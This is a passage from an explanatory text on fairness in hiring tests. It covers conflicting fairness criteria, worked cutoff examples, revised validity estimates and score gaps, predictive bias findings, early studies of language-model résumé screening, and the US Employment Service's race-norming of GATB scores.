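The resulting differences can be large. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives figures for a calibrated score (one that meets the first condition above) when the base rates for two groups are 50% and 30%. If this were a hiring score and an employer selected everyone with at least a 50% chance of success, the employer would reject 28% of qualified people in the first group and 53% in the second. It would select 27% of unqualified people in the first group and 9% in the second.

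Even a test that measures ability in exactly the same way in both groups can miss more of the suitable people in one group than in the other, as Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) show in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*. If people of equal ability have the same chance of any given score, and the groups differ in average ability but not in spread, a single cutoff will select a larger share of the suitable people in the higher-scoring group. Suitable people in the lower-scoring group tend to be closer to the borderline, where a little bad luck on the day is enough for them to be rejected. Borsboom and his co-authors report that some colleagues they asked had thought equal measurement would imply equal error rates.

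Despite these results, a developer can sometimes compromise. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett measure how far a tool departs from equal prediction and from equal error rates. They show that when the applicant data fully reveal group membership, a developer can reduce one departure by accepting a little more of the other. When the data do not fully reveal it, equal prediction may be impossible. Removing race or sex from the data can therefore make a tool less fair by this standard.

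### The price of equal selection rates

The proofs establish that there is a conflict, but not how serious it is. That depends on the size of the gap, the validity of the score and how many people the employer hires. For bell-shaped distributions, an employer can calculate this before using a tool. *Understanding the Impact of Test Validity and Bias on Selection Errors* (Aguinis and Smith, 2007) provides a framework for doing so, in which a group's expected selection rate is the area under its score curve above the cutoff.

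In this example, groups A and B are the same size and have a standardised gap of 0.5 in their scores. Scores are measured in standard deviations from group A's average, so group A averages 0 and group B averages −0.5. The validity is 0.5 in each group and the same prediction line fits both, so an applicant's predicted performance is half their score. Average performance is therefore 0 in group A and −0.25 in group B.

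With a cutoff of 0.5 for everyone, the employer selects 30.9% of group A and 15.9% of group B. The ratio is 0.51, well below four-fifths. The people it selects perform similarly, averaging 0.57 in group A and 0.51 in group B.

If the employer lowers group B's cutoff to 0, it selects 30.9% of each group. Group A's hires still average 0.57, while group B's now average 0.32. The difference is 0.25 standard deviations, the same as the gap between the two groups of applicants. If ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, this difference is 2.5 points.

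Lowering one cutoff also increases the number of people hired, which makes the comparison unfair to the equal-rates policy. Suppose instead that each group has 1,000 applicants and the employer has 467 places, the number it would fill with a single cutoff of 0.5. To select both groups at the same rate, it raises group A's cutoff to about 0.73 and lowers group B's to about 0.23. About 75 people from group A lose their places to 75 people from group B. The hires' average performance falls from about 0.55 to 0.53 standard deviations, a drop of 0.2 points on the rating scale.

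The loss is small because the exchange happens near the cutoff. The applicants from group A who lose their places have an average forecast of about 0.31, and the applicants from group B who replace them have an average forecast of about 0.18. Each exchange therefore lowers expected performance by about 0.13 standard deviations on average, and only 75 of the 467 places are affected. Hiring by lottery would give an average performance of −0.125, so with equal hiring rates the employer still keeps about 97% of the gain from using the score instead of a lottery.

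That loss is modest in this example, which assumes a validity of 0.5, but it grows with the gap between the groups. The average also doesn't show the effect on individual applicants. The employer loses a little across hundreds of hires, while 75 people lose a job they would otherwise have had and 75 others gain one.

The score still satisfies equal prediction in this example, since a given score forecasts the same performance in both groups. The employer has met both demands by using two cutoffs, so applicants with the same forecast can get different decisions. The employer accepts an applicant from group B with a score of 0.3 but rejects an applicant from group A with a score of 0.6. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, describe hiring with a separate threshold for each group. They conclude that reducing differences in how an employer treats the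 groups can widen the differences in their outcomes, and vice versa, and that an employer generally can't eliminate both.

### Equal correlations

A tool can easily have both equal correlation and equal outcomes, because raising or lowering every score in a group by the same amount does not change the correlation between scores and performance in that group.

If we subtract each group's average from its members' scores in the example above, both groups average 0 with the same spread, so any single cutoff selects them at the same rate. The validity is still 0.5 within each group, and the correlation between score and performance across all applicants falls only from 0.51 to 0.50.

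The breach has moved to the intercept. Before the change, the forecast was 0.5S for everyone. With the adjusted scores, the correct forecast is 0.5S for group A and 0.5S − 0.25 for group B. The slopes match, but the lines are 0.25 apart, so Cleary's regression test would find predictive bias. A vendor could truthfully advertise this product as equally valid for both groups and free of adverse impact. Someone who reads "equally valid" as "a given score means the same thing" would be mistaken. (Reporting applicants' standing within their own group, or within-group scoring, works in much the same way.)

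An employer that doesn't know about the adjustment will make avoidable mistakes. Aguinis and Smith call these bias-based selection errors, which come from using a biased test as if it were unbiased. Suppose the employer wants everyone whose forecast performance is at least 0.25. It fits one line, 0.5S − 0.125, to the adjusted scores of both groups and gets a cutoff of 0.75. The correct cutoffs are 0.5 for group A and 1.0 for group B. The employer therefore rejects the 8% of group A who score between 0.5 and 0.75, although they meet its standard, and accepts the 7% of group B who score between 0.75 and 1.0, although on average they fall short of it.

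### Thorndike's and Cole's alternatives

Robert Thorndike, an educational psychologist, noticed in 1971 that when a noisy test uses a single prediction line, the gap between groups can be wider in scores than in performance. In the example above, the groups are 0.25 standard deviations apart in performance but 0.5 apart in scores. Group B will therefore get fewer places than its performance would suggest, even though the predictions for its members are not too low on average.

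Thorndike's solution was to set each group's selection rate in proportion to the share of its members who would succeed. In *Bias in Selection*, Cole gives the example of two groups in which 50% and 80% of people would succeed. Their selection rates should then be in the ratio 50 to 80, so that the number selected divided by the number who would succeed is the same in both groups.

A tool can fail this test badly even when its decisions are equally reliable for both groups. Suppose 300 people apply from each group, and 150 are qualified in group A and 90 in group B. In both groups, 80% of the people the tool selects are qualified, and so are 20% of those it rejects. The tool must then select 150 people from group A and only 50 from group B. Group A gets as many places as it has qualified people, while group B gets 50 places for 90 qualified people. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017)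 proves that some such disparity is unavoidable whenever a tool's decisions are equally reliable and base rates differ, and finds it in the COMPAS data. The share of defendants labeled high-risk was lower than the share who reoffended among white defendants, and higher among Black defendants.

Thorndike's rule has two weaknesses. It governs how many people are hired from each group but not which ones, so an employer could choose carefully from group A and carelessly from group B and still comply. The rule also depends heavily on where the employer draws the line between success and failure. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* shows that, under the usual assumptions about the distributions, a suitable choice of line can justify any disparity between the groups. An employer that wants to hire fewer people from group B could therefore do so by claiming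 that the job needs exceptional people. With a performance gap of 0.25, the permitted ratio is 0.80 if the line is at group A's average, 0.67 if it is one standard deviation higher, and 0.54 if it is two standard deviations higher.

Cole's own criterion deals with the first weakness by giving people who would succeed an equal chance of selection, whatever their group (an equal h in the notation above). Cole argued that applicants who could do the job should not lose out because the employer has a poor test for their group, and that this rule makes the employer responsible for finding a better one. In one of Cole's hypothetical cases, selecting the applicants with the highest forecasts leaves out every minority applicant, although 15.9% of them would succeed. Cole's rule selects 17% of them.

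The following table applies the four rules to the worked example. Group A's cutoff stays at 0.5, which selects 30.9% of its applicants. Applicants count as qualified if they would perform at least 0.5 standard deviations above group A's average, as 30.9% of group A and 22.7% of group B would. The employer selects 53% of the qualified applicants in group A, and 53% of its hires from that group are qualified.

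| Rule | Group B's cutoff | Group B selected | Adverse-impact ratio | Qualified members of B selected | Hires from B who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 0.50 | 15.9% | 0.51 | 35% | 50% |
| Places in proportion to qualified people (Thorndike) | 0.25 | 22.7% | 0.73 | 46% | 46% |
| Equal chances for qualified people (Cole) | 0.09 | 27.6% | 0.90 | 53% | 43% |
| Equal selection rates | 0 | 30.9% | 1.00 | 57% | 42% |

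With one cutoff for both groups, a qualified member of group B has a 35% chance of selection, compared with 53% for a qualified member of group A, even though a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. Each row down the table improves the chances of qualified people in group B and lowers the success rate among the group's hires. Equal selection rates go slightly further than Cole's rule requires and give qualified members of group B a better chance than those in group A.

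Cole compared the rules in a case where 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for a fixed 100 places. The gap between the groups is larger here, at one standard deviation in scores and half a standard deviation in performance. A single cutoff selects 4.5% of the minority and 23.9% of the majority. Thorndike's rule selects 13.3% and 21.6%, and Cole's selects 16.4% and 20.9%. If success means performing above the majority's average, about 76 of the 100 hires succeed with a single cutoff, 75 under Cole's rule and 74 with equal selection rates. The total again falls only slightly, but under Cole's rule about 61% of the minority hires succeed, compared with about 78% of the majority hires.

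### Darlington's four formulas

Darlington's formula for equal prediction, which the previous section introduced, was one of four that put the competing definitions into a common form. Each one sets a permitted correlation between group membership and score. This depends on the correlation between group membership and performance, g, and on the validity of the score, v. Hutchinson and Mitchell match the formulas with later fairness criteria, and the matches with equal prediction, equal error rates and equal outcomes are exact only if the variables follow bell curves. With g = 0.2, the permitted correlations are:

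| Definition of fairness | Formula | v = 0.25 | v = 0.5 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction | g/v | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Thorndike's rule | g | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Equal error rates | g × v | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Equal outcomes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a validity of 0.5, with two groups of equal size, the four definitions permit correlations of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which correspond to standardised score gaps of about 0.87, 0.41, 0.20 and 0. All four definitions sound reasonable, yet the largest gap they permit is more than four times the smallest one above zero.

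We divide by v for equal prediction and multiply by v for equal error rates because the two criteria hold different things fixed. Under equal prediction, once we know someone's score, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their performance. The link of 0.2 between group and performance must then equal the link between group and score multiplied by v, so the link between group and score has to be larger than 0.2. Under equal error rates, once we know someone's performance, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score. The link between group and score is then 0.2 multiplied by v, which is smaller than 0.2.

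The definitions disagree more when the test predicts poorly. At a validity of 0.2, equal prediction would require a correlation of 1 between group and score, so the score would only identify the applicant's group. Below 0.2, no score can satisfy the formula. As validity improves, the first three definitions converge, and for a perfect test they agree. Equal outcomes agrees with them only when g is zero, because all four formulas then give zero.

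Thorndike's rule always falls between equal prediction and equal error rates. Darlington doubted that this compromise would settle anything, saying it "may end up satisfying nobody".

Darlington preferred to make the choice explicit. The employer would decide how much performance it would give up to hire someone from a particular group, then add that amount to the forecast of everyone in the group. If the amount is zero, the employer hires the people with the highest forecasts. In the example with a standardised gap of 0.5, equal selection rates amount to adding 0.25 standard deviations of performance to the forecast of every applicant from group B. In Cole's case with 100 places, adding half a standard deviation equalises the selection rates at 20% of each group.

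## How large is the conflict in real hiring data?

The examples so far have mostly used a validity of 0.5 and a score gap of 0.5. Real tools tend to have lower validity, and their score gaps between Black and white applicants range from almost zero to about 0.8. The standard estimates of validity also fell sharply in 2022, when a group of psychologists found a mistake in how their field had handled missing data.

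### Estimating validity from people already hired

As earlier sections explained, employers have performance data only for the people they hired, and hiring only high scorers lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Testing specialists call this range restriction. Its effect depends on u, the standard deviation of scores among employees divided by the standard deviation among applicants:

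correlation among employees = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants. If r is 0.5 and the employer hires the top 40% on the test, u is 0.56 and the correlation among employees is 0.31. An analyst who knows u can solve the formula for r and recover the 0.5.

Most studies lack the data needed to calculate u. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and then wait for performance data, so they can compare the spread of scores among applicants with the spread among those hired. In a concurrent study, they test people already doing the job and have no applicants for comparison. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 80% of studies are concurrent. For decades, reviewers applied the average u from predictive studies, where restriction can be severe, to every study. But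 the employees in a concurrent study almost never got their jobs through the test being studied, so their scores usually have nearly the same spread as applicants' scores.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose a concurrent study finds a correlation of 0.25, and the true u is 0.95. Correcting with that u gives 0.26, but an analyst who borrows a u of 0.6 from predictive studies will report 0.40.

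The same team had redone the main estimates a year earlier, in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They concluded that selection tools are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than people had thought.

### Validity and score gaps of the main tools

The table compares the revised figures with those in Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, which was the standard source. Both sets allow for noise in the performance ratings. The gap is the white average minus the Black average, in standard deviations. The last column gives the adverse-impact ratio calculated from the gap, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that the employer uses the tool alone and selects the top 20% of white applicants.

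| Tool | Validity (1998) | Validity (revised) | Black–white gap | Adverse-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
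| Conscientiousness (personality) | 0.31 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.91 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers on a set scale. In a work sample, the applicant does part of the job. The biographical questionnaire used here weights each answer by how well it predicted performance among earlier employees. Black applicants score slightly higher on conscientiousness, so the ratio for that measure is the white rate divided by the Black rate.

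In the 1998 figures, work samples and cognitive tests were at or near the top for validity but also had the widest gaps. Cognitive tests mattered most because they are cheap and suit almost any job, including jobs for which applicants have no experience. An employer that wanted good predictions therefore seemed to have to give the cognitive test the most weight and hire few Black applicants.

The structured interview ranks first in the revised figures, with a gap less than a third as wide as the cognitive test's. Sackett and colleagues also calculated how much validity an employer loses by dropping the cognitive test from a combination of six common tools. Validity fell from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but falls only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones. They cite a later review of 113 studies from this century that found an even lower validity for cognitive tests, 0.23, perhaps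 because fewer people now work in manufacturing and employers pay more attention to teamwork.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected. Aguinis and Culpepper quote their argument that some range restriction must have occurred unless employers hired at random or used selection methods unrelated to the test. That seems right, but it doesn't justify returning to the old figure of 0.51. If employees' scores had 90% of the applicants' spread, the correction would raise the figure from 0.31 to 0.34. To get back to 0.51, employees' scores would need to have about 55% of the applicants' spread, roughly what one would see if all the employers in these studies had hired the top 40% of applicants based on the test alone.

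Validity also varies widely around these averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of validities run from 0.18 to 0.66, so an employer with badly designed questions may do worse than one with an off-the-shelf test. The biographical questionnaire has a lower average, but the low end of its range is higher, at 0.26. The gaps are also less certain than they look, because some, including the one for job knowledge tests, were measured among employees instead of applicants. A gap among people who have already been selected may be narrower than the gap among everyone who applied.

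### Why dropping the cognitive test isn't enough

In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* (2024), Berry, Lievens and colleagues repeated the exercise with many combinations of tools. Excluding cognitive tests generally reduced adverse impact substantially, with little or no loss of validity. Employers still had to give up some validity to reach an adverse impact ratio of 0.80, but less than earlier work had implied.

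The table shows part of the reason: even the structured interview fails the four-fifths rule when the employer is selective. Adding a second tool with a modest gap can increase adverse impact, because combining tools can raise the gap as well as the validity. Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a structured interview (gap 0.23, validity 0.42) and a biographical questionnaire (gap 0.33, validity 0.38), and the two are uncorrelated. The combined score has a validity of (0.42 + 0.38)/√2 = 0.57 and a gap of (0.23 + 0.33)/√2 = 0.40, both higher than for either tool alone. Its adverse-impact ratio at the same cutoff is 0.54. In practice the two scores overlap somewhat, which lowers both the combined validity and the combined gap.

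The conflict has shrunk and no longer centres on one kind of test, but an employer that hires a small share of its applicants on the best available evidence will still usually fail the four-fifths rule.

### Do scores predict equally well for each group?

The table gives one validity per tool, as if each tool predicted performance equally well for everyone. Most research on whether validity differs between groups concerns cognitive tests. Berry, Clark and McClure (2011), in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in the Criterion-Related Validity of Cognitive Ability Tests*, pooled results from jobs, colleges and the military. The average correlation between scores and performance was 0.33 for white people, 0.33 for Asian people, 0.30 for Hispanic people and 0.24 for Black people. The samples included more than 900,000 white and 112,000 Black test takers.

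The overall difference between Black and white test takers overstates the one in hiring. Roth, Le and colleagues, in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings* (2014), give the breakdown. In the military the correlations were 0.34 for white and 0.17 for Black personnel, usually with training grades as the performance measure. In civilian jobs they were 0.19 and 0.16. (These are raw correlations, so they are lower than the corrected figures in the table.)

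The difference was larger for the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests that the US Employment Service gave to job seekers. *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* (1989) reports an expert committee's reanalysis of 72 GATB studies, each with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers. The average correlation between test scores and job performance, mostly measured by supervisors' ratings, was 0.19 for nonminority workers and 0.12 for Black workers. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black workers was 0.03 or less, which makes the test little or no better than random selection. However, with about 87 Black workers per study, some of those low figures will be due to sampling error.

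Sex made much less difference. In 37 GATB studies with enough men and women to compare, the average correlations differed by no more than 0.02 on eight of the nine aptitudes. The exception was manual dexterity, which predicted slightly better for women (0.14) than for men (0.09).

Range restriction could explain some of the racial difference. When one group averages lower on a test, the same cutoff excludes a larger share of that group, and the people who remain have more similar scores. Roth and colleagues repeat an illustration from 1979 in which the test is equally valid for both groups, with a true correlation of 0.5, average scores differ by one standard deviation, and the employer hires 40% of white applicants. Among those hired, the correlation would be 0.31 for white employees and 0.23 for Black employees.

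They then checked that cutoffs narrow the spread of scores more among Black applicants than among white applicants in real hiring data. More than 3,000 people took a cognitive test for administrative assistant jobs in a southern state. If the employer had taken the top 80%, the spread of scores would have narrowed to 75% of its original size among white applicants and 64% among Black applicants. For professional jobs at a federal agency, taking the top 40% would have narrowed it to 26% among white applicants and 15% among Black applicants. In simulations, this uneven narrowing was enough to produce the differences seen in jobs and colleges, but not the much larger one in the military.

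This explanation doesn't fit well with the revised validities. It requires the test, or something closely related to it, to have restricted the range of employees' scores, but Sackett and colleagues lowered their estimates because they judged that restriction in most studies is slight. If they are right, uneven restriction can't explain much of the difference in concurrent studies, and cognitive tests probably do predict a little less well for Black workers. If Oh and colleagues are right, the tests may be equally valid for both groups, and more valid than the table shows. All three of those critics also worked on the 2014 paper, so their position is consistent.

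### Which way the forecasts err

Equal prediction concerns whether people with the same score go on to perform equally well. In each of its 72 studies, the GATB committee fitted separate lines relating ratings to scores for Black and nonminority workers. The slopes did not differ significantly in 70 of the studies, so the committee compared the intercepts in those 70 and found a significant difference in 26. In 25 of the 26, the line for nonminority workers was higher, meaning that Black workers received lower ratings than nonminority workers with the same score.

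An employer that fitted one line to everybody would therefore have tended to overpredict Black workers' ratings. The typical error was 0.13 standard deviations for a Black worker whose score was average for the group, 0.05 for someone a standard deviation below that average, and 0.18 for someone a standard deviation above it. In 11 of the 72 studies, however, the common line underpredicted the average Black worker's rating.

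Overprediction may seem odd when the test has such a wide gap to begin with. It follows from the formula in the previous section, which in standard deviations becomes

performance gap = validity × score gap + gap between the lines

The committee cites a review of 53 studies in which race correlated at about 0.2 with performance, whether performance was measured by supervisors' ratings or objectively, such as by units produced. This corresponds to a performance gap of about 0.4. With the revised validity, the cognitive test accounts for 0.31 × 0.79 = 0.24 of that gap, leaving 0.16 between the two groups' regression lines. The gap in test scores is about twice the performance gap, so in one sense the test exaggerates the difference between the groups. Its forecasts for Black applicants are still too high, because it predicts weakly and its forecasts therefore shrink towards the average.

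This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different studies, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the test's estimated validity. With the 1998 estimate of 0.51, the test would account for 0.40 and the lines would coincide. Lowering the estimated validity of cognitive tests made them look worse at predicting performance and, by Cleary's definition, more biased in favour of Black applicants. Any gap between the lines could come from noise in the test, useful qualities that it doesn't measure, or bias in the ratings.

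### The challenge from Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce

By 2010 the profession considered it settled that regression slopes were the same for all groups and that, where intercepts differed, the difference favoured minorities. In *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (2010), Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce argued that the usual regression test tends to produce these findings whether or not they are true.

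Aguinis and colleagues argue that the studies comparing slopes were too small. In several reviews of validation research, the typical study had only about 70 to 110 people. Even large studies can miss a real difference. One analysis of GATB data covered 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.10, and found no difference in slopes. Aguinis and colleagues calculate that it had about a 10% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Reaching the customary 80% would have required about 90,000 white and 32,000 Black workers, along with much more reliable ratings.

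The GATB committee's results support this. The slopes for Black and nonminority workers differed slightly, but almost no single study could detect the difference. Only 2 of the 72 studies had significantly different slopes. When the committee pooled the studies, however, the slope was steeper for nonminority workers in 47 and for Black workers in 25, a split that chance would rarely produce.

Their second complaint is that the regression test finds intercept differences too easily. They consider a hiring test with a validity of 0.5, in which 80% of the variation in scores reflects true ability, and two groups one standard deviation apart. People of equal ability perform equally well in both groups, so the regression test should wrongly find a difference only 5% of the time. With 250 people, a fifth of them from the minority, it does so 12% of the time, and with 1,500 people 46% of the time.

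As the section on equal accuracy showed, these alarms are false only if read as claims about ability. The lines for the noisy score do differ, so the objection leaves the practical finding about forecasts mostly unchanged.

Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, checked for overprediction without using the disputed regression test. They calculated the distance between the regression lines directly from pooled estimates of the group gaps and the tests' validity, corrected for range restriction and noise. Cognitive tests still typically overpredicted Black workers' performance, at every level of job complexity and whether or not the slopes differed.

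*Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* reports one exception, among 972 workers at a garment manufacturer whose performance was measured objectively. Ability scores predicted performance better for Black workers than for white workers, and a common cutoff would have underpredicted Black applicants' performance. Results from one factory can't outweigh 72 studies, but few of those studies had a better measure of performance than supervisors' ratings.

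Studies disagree even on whether cognitive tests underpredict or overpredict Hispanic workers' performance. In 2020 Berry and others combined separate estimates of the score gap, the performance gap and the validity, and found underprediction of 0.21 standard deviations. *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021), which Berry also worked on, took all three numbers from the same 119 studies and found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations. The result of the three-part formula can easily change sign because it is a small difference between two larger quantities, each of which depends on how the analyst corrects for range restriction.

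### The cost with realistic figures

These estimates make the earlier calculation about equal selection rates more realistic. Suppose 800 white and 200 Black people apply for 200 places, and the employer uses a cognitive test with a validity of 0.31 and a gap of 0.79. The employer hires 187 white and 13 Black applicants with one cutoff, compared with 160 and 40 with equal selection rates.

If the same line predicted performance from scores for both groups, equal hiring rates would lower the average performance of the people hired by about 0.02 standard deviations. If Black employees perform 0.16 standard deviations below the line for white employees at the same score, as in the rough calculation above, the drop is about 0.04 standard deviations, or 0.4 points on a rating scale with a standard deviation of 10 points.

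A structured interview with average validity would raise performance by about 1.8 points compared with the test and a single cutoff, and the employer would hire 30 Black applicants instead of 13. Equalising the rates would then barely lower average performance. The choice of tool matters far more here than the choice between fairness criteria. But interviewing 1,000 people properly is expensive, so employers screen applicants with something cheaper first. A poor structured interview, with a validity of 0.18, would also do worse than the test.

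### What is known about AI tools

Employers increasingly use software that reads résumés as a cheap first screen. After Sackett and colleagues published their revision, readers asked how the older tools compared with game-like tests, recorded video interviews and computer-scored essays, but in 2023 there was still no body of evidence on these newer methods. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes research on the validity of language models as limited. Most studies of these models compare selection rates across groups. Studies of accuracy compare the model's output with human ratings or with the people an employer hired, and both standards can reproduce recruiters' mistakes.

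*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), a study by the hiring-software company Eightfold, compared the company's own product, Match Score, with nine general language models. The study used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. A candidate counted as successful after reaching a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, Match Score ranked the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models.

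These impressive numbers measure agreement with employers' decisions, and nobody tracked how the candidates performed once hired. If recruiters had seen Match Score before choosing whom to interview, some of that agreement would reflect the score's influence on their choices. The paper breaks selection rates down by race and sex but gives accuracy only for all candidates together, so a reader can't tell whether any of the ten tools was more accurate for one group than another.

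On equal outcomes, the lowest adverse-impact ratio between racial groups was 0.96 for Match Score and ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 for the language models. Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that an employer doesn't have to choose between accuracy and fairness. However, they counted everyone at or above the median score as selected, which was well over half the candidates for some tools, and a stricter cutoff would lower the ratios. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer sets the cutoff so that only the top 10% of the highest-scoring group pass, Match Score's ratio falls to about 0.87. The ratio for GPT-4o, one of the OpenAI models in the study, falls from 0.77 to about 0.38.

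The widest difference for GPT-4o was between Asian and Native American candidates. The difference between Black and white candidates was small. GPT-4o put 65.9% of Black and 68.5% of white candidates in the top part, which implies a standardised gap of about 0.07, less than a tenth of the gap on cognitive tests. This suggests that résumé scores may conflict with equal outcomes much less than test scores do, but the candidates were applying for many different jobs, so the figures don't show what would happen in a single applicant pool.

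Castleman and colleagues avoided relying on past decisions by creating résumés where one was clearly stronger than another. They used language models to write a basic résumé for each of 186 real job advertisements, then made stronger versions by adding qualifications the advertisement preferred and weaker versions by removing ones it required. A valid screener should always choose the stronger résumé, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 96% of the time, but many models fell short of 95%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger and newer ones did better.

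Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed in race or sex, signalled by a name or by something like an award from a professional association for one group. The models should have declined to choose, but did not do so reliably. In some occupations, including software engineering, some models favoured Black candidates and women. This is evidence of unequal treatment, but it is little evidence of whether the models predict equally accurately for each group. A model could pass both tests perfectly and still be poor at predicting who will do well, because one real applicant seldom has everything another has and more. The researchers similarly call good results necessary but not sufficient.

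In a proper test, researchers would score applicants, have employers hire some of them without using the score, and compare the scores with performance in each group a year or two later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between validities of 0.3 and 0.2, they would need performance data on about 1,400 people from each group. Few employers hire that many people into one job, but a vendor with hundreds of clients could pool their records.

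## What happened when a US job service equalised test scores by race?

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, sent job seekers to employers through state-run offices. By the 1980s it had pooled records comparing test scores with supervisors' ratings in about 500 jobs. In 1981 it gave the offices a way to equalise the scores of different racial groups. By 1989 at least one office in each of 40 states had adopted the new system. Congress banned the adjustment in 1991.

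The test was the GATB, which had been in use since 1947, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. It gained a larger role after the Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that employers must show that a test is related to the job if it screens out minority applicants disproportionately. Few employers could afford a study for every job. *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile article in the magazine Reason, recounts that the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt offered an alternative by extending the results for 500 jobs to all 12,000 occupations in the economy.

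The National Academies' *The VG-GATB Program* describes how the offices were meant to work. "VG" stands for validity generalisation, Hunter and Schmidt's method. Job seekers took the test and the office filed their scores. When an employer reported a vacancy, staff called in people with the required experience, starting with the highest scorers. Military veterans had some priority. Black applicants scored about 0.9 standard deviations below the majority on average, so a strict ranking would have sent few of them to employers.

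### One raw score, three percentiles

The offices dealt with this through within-group scoring, which critics called race-norming. They first combined each applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. They then converted each score to a percentile, using separate tables for Black, Hispanic and "other" applicants. The "other" table covered white and Asian applicants. Reason gives the results for four applicants for a bookkeeping job who all have the same raw score:

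| Applicant's group | Raw score | Reported percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 300 | 83 |
| Hispanic | 300 | 67 |
| Other | 300 | 45 |

The conversion also gave different raw scores the same percentile. In one job family, a Black applicant with 283 points and a white applicant with 327 would both get a 70, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. If both examples use the same tables and scores follow a bell curve, the average scores of the Black and "other" groups were about 43 points apart, or roughly one standard deviation.

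Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group or the conversion tables. They could easily have assumed that two people with a 70 had done equally well on the test, or would do equally well in the job. A handout told applicants that a score of 50 meant they had beaten 49% of the people nationwide who had taken the test. This was untrue, because the score compared them only with people in their own group.

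The tables also had a technical flaw. The service built them from workers who happened to take part in validity studies, and it pooled these workers across jobs before comparing the groups. Suppose majority workers average six points more than minority workers in each of two jobs, but a larger share of minority workers are in the job with lower scores. The pooled gap can then be seven points, which makes the adjustment too large for both jobs. When the National Academies committee applied the conversion to workers in 72 jobs, with a cutoff that half the nonminority workers would pass, the median pass rate for minority workers was 55%. The gap in scores might have been larger among applicants than among these workers, which would have brought the pass rates closer together.

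### What the test was worth

In November 1986 the Justice Department told the Employment Service that within-group scoring was illegal. The Labor Department agreed to delay extending the practice. According to a later account by Uhalde, a Labor Department official, the department commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate the test in 1987. The Academy's committee published *Fairness in Employment Testing*, edited by Hartigan and Wigdor, in 1989.

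The committee put the test's average validity at 0.30, compared with Hunter's 0.5, with about 90% of jobs between 0.20 and 0.40. It rejected Hunter's corrections for range restriction and for noise in the ratings, and found that studies done after 1972 supported a lower figure. As the previous section described, it also found that correlations were lower for Black workers and that a common prediction line tended to overpredict their ratings slightly.

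The lower validity undercut a widely advertised claim that the test could save employers about $80 billion a year. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Economic Claims* goes through the calculation, which uses this formula:

gain per worker = validity × standard deviation of productivity × average score of those hired

Productivity here is in dollars, and scores are in standard deviations from the applicants' average. Hunter assumed a validity of 0.5, a standard deviation of productivity equal to 40% of wages, and employers who hired the top tenth of applicants, whose average score is 1.76. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of 35% of wages. The committee preferred a validity of 0.2, a standard deviation of 20% and an average score of 1.40, which assumes that one applicant in six is hired. Those figures give a gain of 5.6%. The committee thought a gain of $1.5 billion to $10 billion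 more plausible than $80 billion, but even that would not be a gain for the whole economy, because when one firm hires better workers, other firms must hire from the rest.

### The carpenters

The National Academies committee used a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters with GATB scores and supervisor ratings to explain what fairness would mean for such a test. The committee chose arbitrary cutoffs for passing the test and for good performance.

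| | Good, passed | Good, failed | Poor, passed | Poor, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White carpenters | 60 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Black carpenters | 8 | 8 | 5 | 24 |

Among the carpenters who passed, 13% of white carpenters and 38% of Black carpenters were poor performers. Among those who failed, half of the white carpenters and a quarter of the Black carpenters were good at the job. By this comparison, the test overrated Black carpenters.

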